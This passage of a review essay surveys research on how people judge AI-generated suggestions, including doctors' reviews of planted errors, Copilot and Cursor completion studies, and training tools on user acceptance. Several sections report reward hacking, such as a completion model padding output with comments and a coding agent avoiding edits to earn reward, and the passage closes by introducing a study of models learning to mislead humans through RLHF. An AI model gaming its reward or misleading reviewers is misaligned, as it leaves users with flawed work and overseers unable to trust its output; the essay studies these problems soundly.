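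Self-rated beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. The exact figures are unreliable because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Still, the trend is closer to the mammogram results than to the results for the security experts. People who used AI agents more often in their own work did no better.

Rejecting every suggestion also produces a low pass-through rate, so experimenters need to report how people treat sound suggestions too. Kaufman and Murali (2026) did this with 86 Python programmers in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result and raises an error if it isn't. One faulty assertion checked a function that lists the items two lists share, without repeats. It compared the function's result with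 a list that could contain repeats, so it would raise an error on some correct answers.

The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and about 51% of the incorrect ones. Their ability to tell the two apart was weak (d′ of about 0.6), and they were biased towards accepting. They were about equally confident in both kinds of judgement.

*EduPanel* (2026) reports that experts reviewing an AI system's ratings of teaching videos were somewhat better at telling planted errors from correct ratings. They disagreed with 44% of planted errors and 10% of correct ratings (a d′ of about 1.1). They caught 29% of errors of two points and 55% of errors of four. However, they rarely revised their own ratings after spotting an error. They changed 21% of those ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

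Both figures are also needed to interpret the one experiment here that planted faults in grey text at the cursor. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, built a completion tool that sometimes suggested a wrong line on purpose, such as one that counted down when the student needed to count up. Among 55 students in a programming course, those who accepted more suggestions with Tab also accepted more of the wrong ones (a correlation of 0.73). The correlation alone doesn't show that frequent accepters are worse at telling good lines from bad, since they may accept more of both.

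### Warnings, explanations and second opinions

General warnings have not worked well in these experiments. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a study of chest X-rays in which clinicians followed incorrect AI advice even after learning that the system was unreliable. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unmodified suggestions. Since everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course reduced the effect.

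Feedback on a person's own mistakes may work better than a warning. Dissanayake and colleagues told participants at the start that the supplied tests covered only basic functions, but many still relied on them. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may account for some of the increase.

The effect of seeing the agent fail seemed to wear off quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

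To test whether explanations help people check suggestions, Kaufman and Murali added a plain-English comment to some assertions. The comments gave no overall benefit. Poor comments lowered accuracy compared with good ones, and raised confidence compared with no comment. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

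Citations are a more promising kind of explanation, since a reader can check the claim against the source. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer questions about skin diseases, first alone and then with an AI system's answer and its sources. The errors were the system's own rather than planted. The physicians' overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

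The harm was concentrated in cases where a citation seemed to support a wrong answer. When physicians were right and the system was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no citation supported the system, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. These numbers are small, and nobody assigned the citations at random. Physicians who already found the wrong answer convincing may have been more likely to think its citations supported it. Removing citations could also do harm, because physicians adopted correct advice 77% of the time when a citation seemed to support it and 34% when none did.

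Another possible safeguard is a second AI system that reviews the work. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more minor problems in code but no additional serious ones, and didn't save time. The reviews had drawn their attention to other parts of the code.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested AI reviewers by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information from a paper. People may also have difficulty with omissions. *For the record*, a review of dictation tools in healthcare, notes that they are hard to spot because the reader has to recognise what is absent. The errors in the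 drafts that missed a blood clot and ketoacidosis were also omissions.

### From the experiment to ordinary work

Planted faults are usually much more common than faults in ordinary use. They appeared in 22% of the patient messages and 30% of the mammograms in the main test. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), half of the 20 brain scans had at least one false AI finding. Researchers plant faults this often because they would otherwise need far more cases, but doing so affects two rates in opposite directions.

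The share of finished work that is faulty is higher in these experiments than it would be in real use. If only 1% of drafts in a real clinic were faulty and doctors still missed two thirds of them, about 7 in every 1,000 messages sent would be faulty, compared with about 150 in the experiment.

The measured pass-through rate is probably too low, because people who rarely meet a fault are less likely to notice one. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes this as a well-documented finding about people who watch for a rare signal, and adds that they perform worse the longer they watch. The data labellers described earlier showed the same pattern. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If that can happen when one draft in five is faulty, vigilance should decline further when only one in a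 hundred is.

Some of this decline would be reasonable. Under the formula for the best acceptance threshold, a doctor should require about 28 times as much evidence of a fault before rejecting a draft when 1% of drafts are faulty as when 22% are. People tend to adjust less than this, but even a partial adjustment would let a larger share of faults through. If the clinic's doctors missed 90% of faulty drafts instead of two thirds, 9 in every 1,000 messages sent would be faulty, which is still far below the experiment's 15%.

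Participants also know they are being watched, which probably makes them more careful and lowers the pass-through rate further. Researchers often hide the purpose of the experiment to limit this, with mixed success. Some security experts in Oh and colleagues' experiment sensed that it was about security. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants suspected a trap after seeing the first round's results and checked more thoroughly in the second.

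The lack of real consequences can also make the measured pass-through rate too high, because participants may check less carefully when a missed error won't make a patient ill or lose a customer money. Another participant in the agent study said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that a serious one would have got more checking. But real work brings deadlines and interruptions that an experiment may lack, so higher stakes don't guarantee more careful checking.

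We can't tell from these experiments which bias is largest. Researchers could find out by varying them, for example by paying some participants for each fault they catch or by planting faults in 5% of cases for one group and 30% for another. Hutchison and colleagues came closer to ordinary conditions by putting faults into a class exercise without telling the students. Nobody could responsibly do that with messages to real patients unless something stopped the faulty ones from going out.

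The choice of faults can matter as much as the setting. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed one defect 75% of the time and another only 8% of the time, a difference the researchers had not noticed when they piloted the tasks. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which concerns AI-assisted writing, describes errors that could plausibly come from a misread instruction or incomplete reasoning, made so that participants would have to think about them. Such errors are more realistic than obvious blunders, but planting only subtle errors will produce a higher pass-through rate than the tool's usual mistakes would. Litvak acknowledges that nobody knows how well his planted errors match those in real papers.

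Human review works well for some kinds of fault. According to *For the record*, it reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor who has just dictated a note knows what it should say, and she has good reason to read it closely when errors are that common. Neither was true of the doctors who reviewed drafts they hadn't written.

### How much 80 judgements can show

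Biro and colleagues' figure of two thirds comes from 20 doctors who each saw four faulty drafts, or 80 judgements. If these were independent, the usual formula would give the margin of error:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With p at 0.67 and n at 80, the margin is about 10 percentage points, so the pass-through rate is plausibly between roughly 56% and 77%. But a careful doctor is likely to catch several errors and a hurried one to miss several, so four judgements by one person carry less information than four by different people. The standard correction divides the number of judgements by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number per person and ρ is how strongly one person's judgements resemble each other, from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.3, the 80 judgements are worth about 42 independent ones, and the margin grows to 14 points. If every doctor either caught all four errors or missed all four,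 the margin would be 21 points.

These ranges apply only to other doctors who see the same four drafts. The four errors had similar miss rates, but another four might not. If miss rates had a standard deviation of about 25 points across errors, the average over four errors would have a standard deviation of about 12 points. Combined with the differences between doctors, at a ρ of 0.3, that would widen the margin to almost 30 points. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that doctors can miss a large share of serious errors in AI drafts, but the experiment doesn't show whether a particular hospital's doctors would miss 50% or 80%.

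Comparing two designs takes even more people. To have a good chance of detecting that a warning cuts the pass-through rate from 67% to 50%, researchers would need about 130 independent judgements in each group. That is 33 doctors per group with four faulty drafts each, or about 63 if ρ is 0.3. They could use fewer doctors by planting more faults in the same number of drafts, but that would make the experiment even less like ordinary work. At a realistic rate of, say, one faulty draft in a hundred, each doctor would have to read about 400 drafts to see four faulty ones.

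## How people choose among suggestions: order, number, effort and habit

People accepted many of the flawed suggestions in the experiments with planted faults, so they often choose what to keep for reasons other than safety. Studies of programmers at work suggest that a suggestion's position on the screen, its familiar look and the typing it saves all affect the choice.

### Choosing from a pane of ten

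Barke and colleagues watched 20 programmers, 15 from universities and 5 from industry, talk through their work with Copilot. Fourteen of them used the pane that shows up to ten suggestions, mostly when they were unsure how to proceed.

The first suggestion got the most attention. One participant believed Copilot ranked the list, so the top suggestion must be closest to what they wanted. Another studied the first one closely and skimmed the rest. This is anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information. In the early test by Pearce and colleagues, Copilot's highest-scoring suggestion was vulnerable almost as often as the average one, so anchoring on it would have made a programmer's code almost no safer.

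Five participants often took only part of a suggestion, and some combined pieces from several. Combining pieces can create a flaw that none of the suggestions had, which a count of flawed suggestions would miss. Suppose one suggestion for the shop's search page rejects any name with characters other than letters, then pastes the name into the query. Another skips that check but uses a parameterised query. Both are safe from SQL injection, but a programmer who combines the start of the second with the query from the first gets a vulnerable page.

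Participants also trusted a method more if it appeared in several suggestions. One participant, working with an unfamiliar networking library, saw that all the suggestions called the same method and accepted the first suggestion offered at the cursor. This participant was "pretty confident" because Copilot seemed to have seen the pattern often enough.

Agreement among the suggestions is weak evidence that they are right, because they all come from one model. Suppose the model uses the right method in 95% of its suggestions on 80% of requests, and uses one wrong method just as often on the other 20%. A single suggestion is then right 77% of the time. When three suggestions agree, the method they share is right only 80% of the time. Three separate sources, each right 77% of the time and making their mistakes independently, would be right 97% of the time when they agreed.

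Agreement among suggestions helps more with one-off errors than with repeated ones. Most of the package names that newer models invented in *WildCode Revisited* appeared only once, so a name that appears in every suggestion is less likely to be invented. But an insecure coding pattern that the model learned from its training data will also appear in every suggestion.

A longer list also takes effort to read. Five participants disliked the pane because it added to their mental load. One of them spent a long time trying to tell the suggestions apart and wanted the tool to highlight the differences.

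### The top one of two

In *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of order in everyday programming. They built a free Visual Studio Code extension that shows two completions from different models, one above the other. The programmer presses Tab to accept the top one, presses Shift-Tab to accept the bottom one, or keeps typing to reject both. Over three months, 1,642 people made 11,604 choices.

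The extension put the two completions in random order, so people who chose purely on quality would have picked the top one about half the time. They picked it 86% of the time. One simple reading is that 72% of choices went to the top completion whatever it contained, and the other 28% were based on quality and split evenly between the two positions.

Tab, which accepts the top completion, is easier to press than Shift-Tab, which accepts the bottom one, so Chi and colleagues checked whether people were pressing Tab automatically. People took a median of 6 seconds to choose the top completion and 9 seconds to choose the bottom one, and the researchers conclude that the choice was not automatic. However, 6 seconds is long enough to read one short completion and accept it without looking at the other. Consistent with this, people who chose the bottom completion took longer when the two were very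 similar, as they would if they were comparing them, but people who chose the top one did not.

Stopping at the first acceptable completion is often sensible, since reading a second one takes time and may gain nothing. But it also means a second option does little for safety. Suppose each completion has an independent 20% chance of being flawed, and the 28% of people who compare them always choose an unflawed one if there is one. The share of flawed choices still falls only from 20% to about 16%.

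Position mattered far more than which model wrote the code. Based on the published scores, the highest-rated of the ten models would beat the lowest-rated about 55% of the time. The gap is small partly because most people took the top completion. If only 28% of choices depended on merit, the better model would win about 70% of those choices. People also tended to prefer the longer completion, and were less likely to accept either one when the pair took longer to appear.

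The order of completions could therefore work as a safety measure. If only one of two completions is flawed and people don't notice the flaw, they would choose the flawed one 86% of the time when it is on top and 14% of the time when it is below. A tool that scanned its own completions could move a suspicious one down without hiding it.

Showing completions in random order removes most of the effect of position when ranking models, because each model benefits from the top position about equally often. It doesn't help someone who wants to know why a person preferred a particular piece of code. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, therefore kept only cases where the programmer had chosen the second completion, because those programmers had probably looked at both. This leaves about one choice in seven, and probably overrepresents cases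 where the top completion was visibly bad.

These more deliberate choices did follow something visible in the code. On a sample of 30 examples, the majority view of human annotators matched the programmer's choice 83% of the time. Mittal and colleagues used an AI model and engineers' comments to identify what distinguished the options in completions, chat answers and requested edits. They grouped the results into 16 themes, such as clarity, conciseness and error handling. Security was not among them, though few of the pairs may have differed in how secure they were. Programmers choosing completions gave more weight to clarity than AI judges did, and less to whether the code's logic fitted the task. Clear code can still be insecure, as with the shop's pasted-together query, which is very easy to read.

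### Fast and slow reading

How carefully people read a suggestion depends on whether they already know what they want to write. When the programmers in Barke and colleagues' study knew what came next, they used Copilot to type it faster and judged its suggestions by looking for expected function names and control structures, such as loops and conditions. One programmer immediately rejected a loop because they wanted a function that calls itself.

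This kind of reading is poorly suited to finding security flaws. Barke and colleagues cite older research in which programmers who saw a piece of code briefly were best at answering questions about its control flow, meaning the order in which steps run, and worse at questions about how data moves through it. SQL injection depends on how data moves. The safe and unsafe versions of the shop's query can have the same steps in the same order and differ only in how the customer's input reaches the database. The study did not test security, but it helps explain how a programmer could accept an injectable line that "looks right".

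When participants didn't know how to proceed, they read Copilot's suggestions more carefully, ran the code or looked up the documentation. They spent 249 minutes in total using Copilot this way, compared with 105 minutes using it to type faster. But they also tended to understand this code less, so they were less equipped to judge it. One participant never finished the task because Copilot's code opened a file as read-only and then failed when writing to it. The participant spent a long time adding code to fix a different problem.

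Participants' attitude to length also depended on whether they knew what to write. One who knew dismissed a 16-line suggestion after four seconds. Another, who was still exploring, accepted 40 lines because they were close enough to modify. People in Copilot Arena preferred longer completions, but Chi and colleagues counted only cases where the person accepted one of the two completions, so their finding is compatible with the quick dismissals.

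Suggestions can also remind people of something they had forgotten. One participant, writing a chat program, saw Copilot add a check that two users were distinct, and said they probably wouldn't have remembered the check on the first attempt.

The kind of task also affects how often people accept suggestions. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2024), acceptance rates differed by 17.1% between a data-manipulation task and one involving classes and routine code. A team's acceptance rate may therefore change only because its work has changed.

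### Viewing time and the Tab key

Hutchison and colleagues gave 55 students an hour to solve a Java problem with Clover, a tool that suggested one line at a time. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong, and the researchers recorded whether students accepted these and how long they looked at each suggestion. On average, a suggestion stayed on screen for 12.2 seconds before the student did anything, but individual students' averages ranged from under 2 seconds to 39 seconds.

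Students who looked longer accepted a smaller share of the wrong lines, though the link was weak. The correlation was −0.26, on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.73 for how often they pressed Tab. Squaring the correlations suggests that viewing time accounts for roughly 7% of the variation between students' ranks, and Tab use for roughly 53%. With 55 students, a simple test of the viewing-time result gives a p-value of about 0.055, so it could be chance.

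The larger correlation is partly built into the measures, since students fail the check by accepting a wrong line. The weaker one has a similar problem, because Clover timed each suggestion until the student's next action, including typing something else. A student who ignored a wrong line while thinking about the problem would be recorded as viewing it for a long time and passing the check. To find out whether longer viewing helps people spot errors, researchers would have to vary viewing time and compare how many sound and wrong lines each group accepts.

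Clover also counted a check as passed if the student accepted the wrong line and then immediately changed it. That is fair only if the change fixed the error, and the doctors' edits to drafted messages often didn't fix the errors in them.

Students who accepted more wrong lines did only slightly worse on the task (a correlation of −0.17). They ran their programs 15.5 times on average, which would soon expose an error such as a counter that goes down instead of up. Accepting suggestions quickly and testing them afterwards can work for errors like that, but not for a query vulnerable to injection, which would pass the same tests.

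*Usability and Interactions with Copilot for Novice Programmers* (2023) describes how some beginning students drifted from one incorrect suggestion to the next and became lost. When a student accepts a wrong line, it becomes part of the context for the next suggestion.

### One accepted edit leads to another

With next-edit suggestions, the steps in this sequence follow each other much more closely. Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Tab, Tab, Bug*, examined the published source code of two editors that offer them, Visual Studio Code with Copilot and Zed. The process starts when the programmer types, deletes or undoes something, or just moves the cursor. The tool then collects the code around the cursor, the programmer's recent edits and recently viewed code, related definitions from other files and any current error messages.

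The model then rewrites a marked region of the code. The tool compares the new version with the old one and shows the differences as a proposed edit, or shows nothing if the model made no change. Accepting the proposal is itself an edit, so it can start the process again. The programmer sees the proposal but not the material that led to it, so she may not know, for example, that a line she had already deleted influenced it.

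Lyu and colleagues tested these tools in Java scenarios where an insecure edit was a likely continuation. Zeta, the open model used in Zed, produced insecure results in 74% of cases on average across 12 kinds of scenario. Four editors (Cursor, Copilot, Trae and Zed) averaged 78%. Zeta's figure falls to about 55% if every test run counts equally instead of every kind of scenario, because one kind with a fairly low rate supplied 3,000 of its 4,100 runs. Lyu and colleagues say none of these figures estimates how often the tools fail in ordinary work, because they designed the scenarios to bring out the failures.

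| Insecure result | Zeta | Average of four editors |
|---|---|---|
| After the programmer logs a harmless value, the tool proposes logging a sensitive one | 82% | 88% |
| The tool replaces a component but leaves out the security settings it needs | 46% | 63% |
| After the programmer fixes a flaw, the tool jumps past other instances of it | 90% | 53% |
| The tool stops making suggestions before a security fix is complete | 43% | 83% |
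| The tool proposes an insecure edit after a series of sound ones | 69% | 85% |

The third and fourth rows describe situations that can lead to omission errors. A programmer who follows the tool from place to place may never look at the lines in between, and may assume she has finished when no suggestion appears. No flawed suggestion is shown in these cases, so being better at spotting flawed suggestions wouldn't help her.

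The 69% in the last row describes what the model proposed, since no programmers took part in the test. Lyu and colleagues present it as the rate at which insecure edits are accepted, and as evidence that a run of good suggestions makes people complacent, which is a stronger reading than the test supports. That effect is plausible, though, and the small comparison by Dissanayake and colleagues also suggests it.

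### What people say about checking

Lyu and colleagues also surveyed people about how they use next-edit suggestions. They received 385 responses, including 241 from professional developers, and kept 269 after removing people who failed an attention check. The percentages are for those 269, about 64% of whom were professionals.

Of these respondents, 81.1% had noticed insecure suggestions, but only 12.3% said they explicitly checked the security of suggested code. Another 57.2% focused on whether the code worked, and 14.9% relied only on running the usual tests. These three shares add up to less than 100%, which is consistent with each person having picked one main method. If so, some of the 57.2% may also check security, in which case 12.3% would understate the share who ever do.

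The two headline figures are compatible because someone can come across an obvious password in a suggestion without routinely looking for security flaws. The 81.1% also can't include people who saw insecure suggestions but never realised they were insecure.

Only 28.6% said they always reviewed suggestions thoroughly, while 32.0% said they skimmed them or rarely examined them. Asked why they accepted code, 55.0% said it looked clean, and 37.9% said they accepted unreviewed code to avoid typing something long or complex. Saving effort therefore favours acceptance, because pressing Tab avoids both typing and checking.

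Most respondents came from one international company and the rest from one university, so other developers may behave differently. People may also overstate how careful they are. One participant in Barke and colleagues' study said they would "always check" Copilot's code line by line. The same participant and others described judging suggestions by their control structures when working fast. Both descriptions may be accurate, but a survey question about "usual" behaviour would probably capture only one.

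People's behavior suggests that even the survey's modest figures may overstate their attention to security. Only two of the 44 developers in the trial by Mousavi and colleagues deliberately mentioned security in their requests to Copilot. Checking can also be ineffective. Some programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment only reran an existing example, but they would still count as checking in a survey that asks whether people check.

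### Making acceptance slower

If the ease of pressing Tab is part of the problem, a tool could make acceptance slower. The benefit depends on whether the extra time helps people tell flawed suggestions from sound ones or just makes them accept fewer suggestions.

Suppose the programmer who accepts 30% of sound suggestions and 20% of flawed ones faces a delay that halves both rates. Out of 1,000 suggestions, she now accepts 10 flawed ones instead of 20, but her per-accepted-output failure rate is still 6.9%. She also has to write 145 more pieces of code herself. If 10% of the code she writes is flawed, her total rises from 91 flawed pieces to about 96. If only 2% is flawed, her total falls from 34 to about 27. So a delay that doesn't improve her judgement reduces flaws only if the code she writes is flawed less often than the code she accepts.

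In Chi and colleagues' data, people accepted slower completions less often, but a wait before a completion appears doesn't give them more time to read it. A better test would be to show the completion and then pause before Tab starts to work.

Lyu and colleagues think short delays explain two of the differences between Zeta and the four editors. Commercial editors hold back some suggestions to avoid overwhelming the user. The researchers think this interrupts rapid jumps from place to place, which would account for the fall from 90% to 53% in the table. They also think it makes the tools stop offering suggestions in the middle of a fix, which would account for the rise from 43% to 83%. The editors also use different models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the delays.

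A tool could also make people type a suggestion out. Some students in Hutchison and colleagues' study did this without being asked, and it was the only behaviour associated with accepting fewer wrong lines. But it happened just 71 times, and students who choose to copy a line by hand may be more careful anyway. In 53 of those cases they changed the line immediately afterwards, which suggests at least some of them were thinking about it.

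*Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (2024) looks for ways to make learners engage with generated code, because they may accept it without fully understanding it. Techniques that help students learn may not make code safer. A programmer who has never heard of SQL injection can type out the shop's query by hand, understand what every part is for and still not see the flaw. A warning about that line might help her more. Lyu and colleagues similarly recommend that the tool check each suggestion for security problems and show the result beside it before the programmer decides.

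## What usage logs show, and why acceptance is a poor measure of safety

Companies that run suggestion tools have far more data on what people accept than any experiment could collect. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that the code editor Cursor handles over 400 million requests a day for its completion feature, Tab. Cursor's logs show which suggestions people accept, but not which ones are flawed. Companies nevertheless use acceptance both to decide which suggestions to show and to train the models that write them.

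### What a log records

In the Copilot data that Mozannar and colleagues used to design their filter, each entry has a time, an action (shown, accepted or rejected), the code sent to the model and the suggestion that came back. Copilot records a rejection if the programmer simply keeps typing. The data covers two weeks of ordinary work by 535 Python programmers at Microsoft, who saw 168,807 suggestions and accepted 33,523, or about 20%. (The paper gives the rate as 21.4%, which doesn't match its own counts.)

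Some tools record more than whether a suggestion was accepted. The company tool in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) logs how much of a suggestion the developer accepted and what she changed before the next one appeared. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) saved each participant's code every 15 seconds, so they could check whether accepted text was still there.

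None of these logs records whether a suggestion was flawed. They do store the suggestions, so a company could run a scanner over everything it showed and calculate a pass-through rate for the flaws the scanner recognises. None of the three papers reports doing this.

Even the record of acceptance is ambiguous. *The RealHumanEval* notes that programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it with normal code colouring, then delete it, and that they sometimes reject one by accident. A programmer who keeps typing may have judged the suggestion bad or may never have looked at it. In earlier work, Mozannar and colleagues had 21 programmers review their sessions and label what they had been doing at each point, such as thinking or reading documentation. A model correctly predicted whether they accepted a suggestion 84% of the time with these labels, compared with 62% without. Acceptance therefore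 depends partly on what the person is doing when the suggestion appears.

### What predicts acceptance

Mozannar and colleagues used only the log to predict the decisions of programmers their model had never seen, with 81% accuracy. This is only slightly better than predicting a rejection every time, which would be right nearly 80% of the time. A better test is whether the model scores an accepted suggestion higher than a rejected one. It did so for 78% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and 63% for a version with no information about the suggestion itself.

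Jiang and colleagues analysed six months of logs from 113 developers on 12 projects at a large technology company, covering about 66,000 interactions (66,329 in the paper's abstract, 66,239 in its text). They compared accepted and rejected suggestions on more than 50 features. Accepted suggestions tended to come from developers and projects with more acceptances in the previous week, and from older versions of the editor. The length of the suggestion and its similarity to the code above it made no significant difference.

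Their prediction model was right 92% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions. The company's existing filter was right 38% of the time on the same set, which is worse than random guessing. The two most useful features for prediction were the editor's version and the developer's past acceptance rate. The company says the version matters because its model was trained on older code and suits newer software less well.

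These results don't show that a suggestion's content is unimportant. Mozannar and colleagues gave their model a numerical summary of each suggestion's text and Copilot's own confidence score, and these improved its predictions considerably. Jiang and colleagues measured only cruder properties, such as length.

Jiang and colleagues also found that developers whose suggestions were longer and slower on average accepted more, while the length and delay of the particular suggestion made no significant difference. They conclude that developers prefer longer suggestions and will wait for them, but the developers who accepted more may have been doing different work.

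If past habits and software versions predict acceptance this well, a team's acceptance rate can change when a colleague leaves or the editor updates, even if the share of flawed suggestions stays the same. Rates also differ widely between settings. The Microsoft programmers accepted about 20% of suggestions, and the participants in *The RealHumanEval* accepted 11%. Developers at the company ZoomInfo accepted about a third, according to *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025). That paper proposes using only the developer's behaviour to decide whether to generate a suggestion, which could raise the acceptance rate without any examination of the code.

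### Deciding when a suggestion is worth showing

Mozannar and colleagues base their own filter on time. Showing a suggestion costs the programmer the time she spends waiting for it and checking it. If she accepts it, she saves the difference between writing the code and editing the suggestion. On average, a suggestion saves time only if the chance that she accepts it is above:

(checking time + waiting time) / (writing time − editing time)

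Suppose checking takes 5 seconds, waiting 1, writing 30 and editing 6. The threshold is then 6/24, or 25%. Nobody can measure all these times reliably from a log, so the filter estimates only the chance of acceptance and hides suggestions below a cut-off. It works in two stages to save computing. If rejection already looks very likely from the recent session, for instance because the programmer has rejected the last 30 suggestions, the tool doesn't generate a new one. On past data, the filter could hide 25% of suggestions, 95% of which the programmers had rejected. It could avoid generating about half of the suggestions it hid.

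The formula has no term for flaws. Suppose 6.9% of the suggestions she accepts are flawed, compared with 2% of the code she writes herself, and each flaw eventually takes five minutes to fix. Accepting a suggestion then adds about 15 seconds of expected repair time, which raises the threshold from 25% to about 65%. Some flaws, such as one that leaks a customer table, would do far more harm than ten minutes of lost work. But even at ten minutes per flaw, the expected repair time exceeds the 24 seconds she saves, so the suggestion isn't worth showing even if she is certain to accept it.

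### Training a model on what people accept

A filter leaves the model itself unchanged. Cursor instead trained the Tab model on users' choices through reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a model to earn more of a numerical reward. Jackson and colleagues explain it with a simplified example in which the model should show a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. The reward is 0.75 if the user accepts the suggestion, −0.25 if she rejects it and 0 if the model shows nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

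0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so below that point the model does better by showing nothing.

Cursor trains the model in repeated rounds. The model's output is partly random, so it produces different suggestions in similar situations. Cursor records which ones users accept, then adjusts the model to make choices with high rewards more likely and those with low rewards less likely. Because the method needs data from the current version of the model, Cursor releases each new version to users before the next adjustment. Each round takes one and a half to two hours. The actual reward also depends on a suggestion's size and on jumps to other places in the code.

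Flaws affect this reward only through users' choices. For the programmer who accepts 30% of sound suggestions and 20% of flawed ones, the average reward is 0.05 for a sound suggestion and -0.05 for a flawed one, so training on her choices would teach the model to hold back flawed suggestions. For the programmer who finds flawed code more convincing, and accepts 30% of sound suggestions and 40% of flawed ones, the average reward for a flawed suggestion is 0.15, three times that for a sound one, so training on his choices would make the model worse. If users can't see a type of flaw at all, the reward neither encourages nor discourages it.

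The reward also comes when the user presses Tab, before she has run the code. An accepted suggestion therefore counts as a success even if she finds a bug in it a minute later, or if it contains a security flaw that nobody finds.

Jackson and colleagues report that the new Tab model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the old one and has a 28% higher acceptance rate. GitHub has published similar figures for three versions of Copilot's next-edit suggestions. Multiplying the two changes gives the approximate change in the number of accepted suggestions.

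| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Suggestions accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot next-edit, April 2025 | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot next-edit, May 2025 | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot next-edit, November 2025 | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

These are the companies' own figures, and the last column assumes that the percentages are relative to the previous version. In three of the four releases, people accepted about as many suggestions as before but saw fewer that they didn't want. That makes the tool less distracting. But if the same share of accepted suggestions were flawed, about as many flawed suggestions entered people's code as before.

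### Short suggestions and retained characters

GitHub originally trained Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that focusing heavily on this measure can favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. This is because a short suggestion has fewer places to go wrong. If each line of a five-line suggestion has an independent 90% chance of being what the programmer wants, she will want the first line 90% of the time but all five only 59%.

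Mozannar and colleagues tested this idea on 164 Python problems with known solutions. They trained a model to predict acceptance from Copilot's logs, then used it to score every beginning of each correct solution, from the first fragment of a word to the whole answer. When they gave the model only the problem's description, its scores did not clearly favor short or long beginnings. When they also gave it at least one line of the solution, the highest-scoring beginning for more than 60 of the problems ended within the first fifth of the remaining code. For at least 40, it was a single word or symbol. This bias toward short suggestions may come partly from Copilot, since the model was trained only on the kinds of suggestion that Copilot showed.

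Shorter suggestions also make a tool look safer when flaws are counted per suggestion. If 20% of five-line suggestions contain one insecure line, offering the same code one line at a time lowers the share of insecure suggestions to 4%, although a programmer who accepts everything ends up with identical code.

GitHub now also optimises for "accepted and retained characters", which counts how much accepted text stays in the code. GitHub reports a 20% increase in this measure and a 12% increase in acceptance rate for its newer completion model. An early version of that model wrote completions that were too long and full of comments, because these earned a higher reward, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

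Cursor's *Real time RL for Composer* describes a similar problem with the company's coding agent, which began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits because the reward didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the agent was making fewer and fewer edits and changed the reward. The side effect was easy to see in both cases, but a rise in flaws that users can't recognise would not show up in acceptance or retention figures.

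Developers often can't use the alternative of rewarding code that runs correctly. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of training methods, explains that completions are often fragments that don't run by themselves. Researchers therefore reward other things, such as similarity to the code a person originally wrote, but a model can then earn a high score by matching an insecure original.

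GitHub uses a large AI model to grade next-edit suggestions on whether the edit is correct and whether the displayed change is easy to read. Readable changes are easier to check, but people may also be more likely to accept them without checking, since more than half of the respondents in the survey by Lyu and colleagues had accepted code because it looked clean.

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes the data for a newer model that handles both grey text and next-edit suggestions. In one stage of reinforcement learning, the right answer is to suggest nothing in 13,749 of the 65,914 examples (21%). The examples fall into 12 categories, such as "partial edits" and "no edit desired", and none is specifically about security. Teaching a model when not to interrupt doesn't make its suggestions safe, though GitHub may deal with security elsewhere, as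 it did with its 2023 filter.

### Whether the training makes flaws more convincing

A model trained on approval could become better at getting approval without becoming better at the task. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with small models that are now well out of date. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

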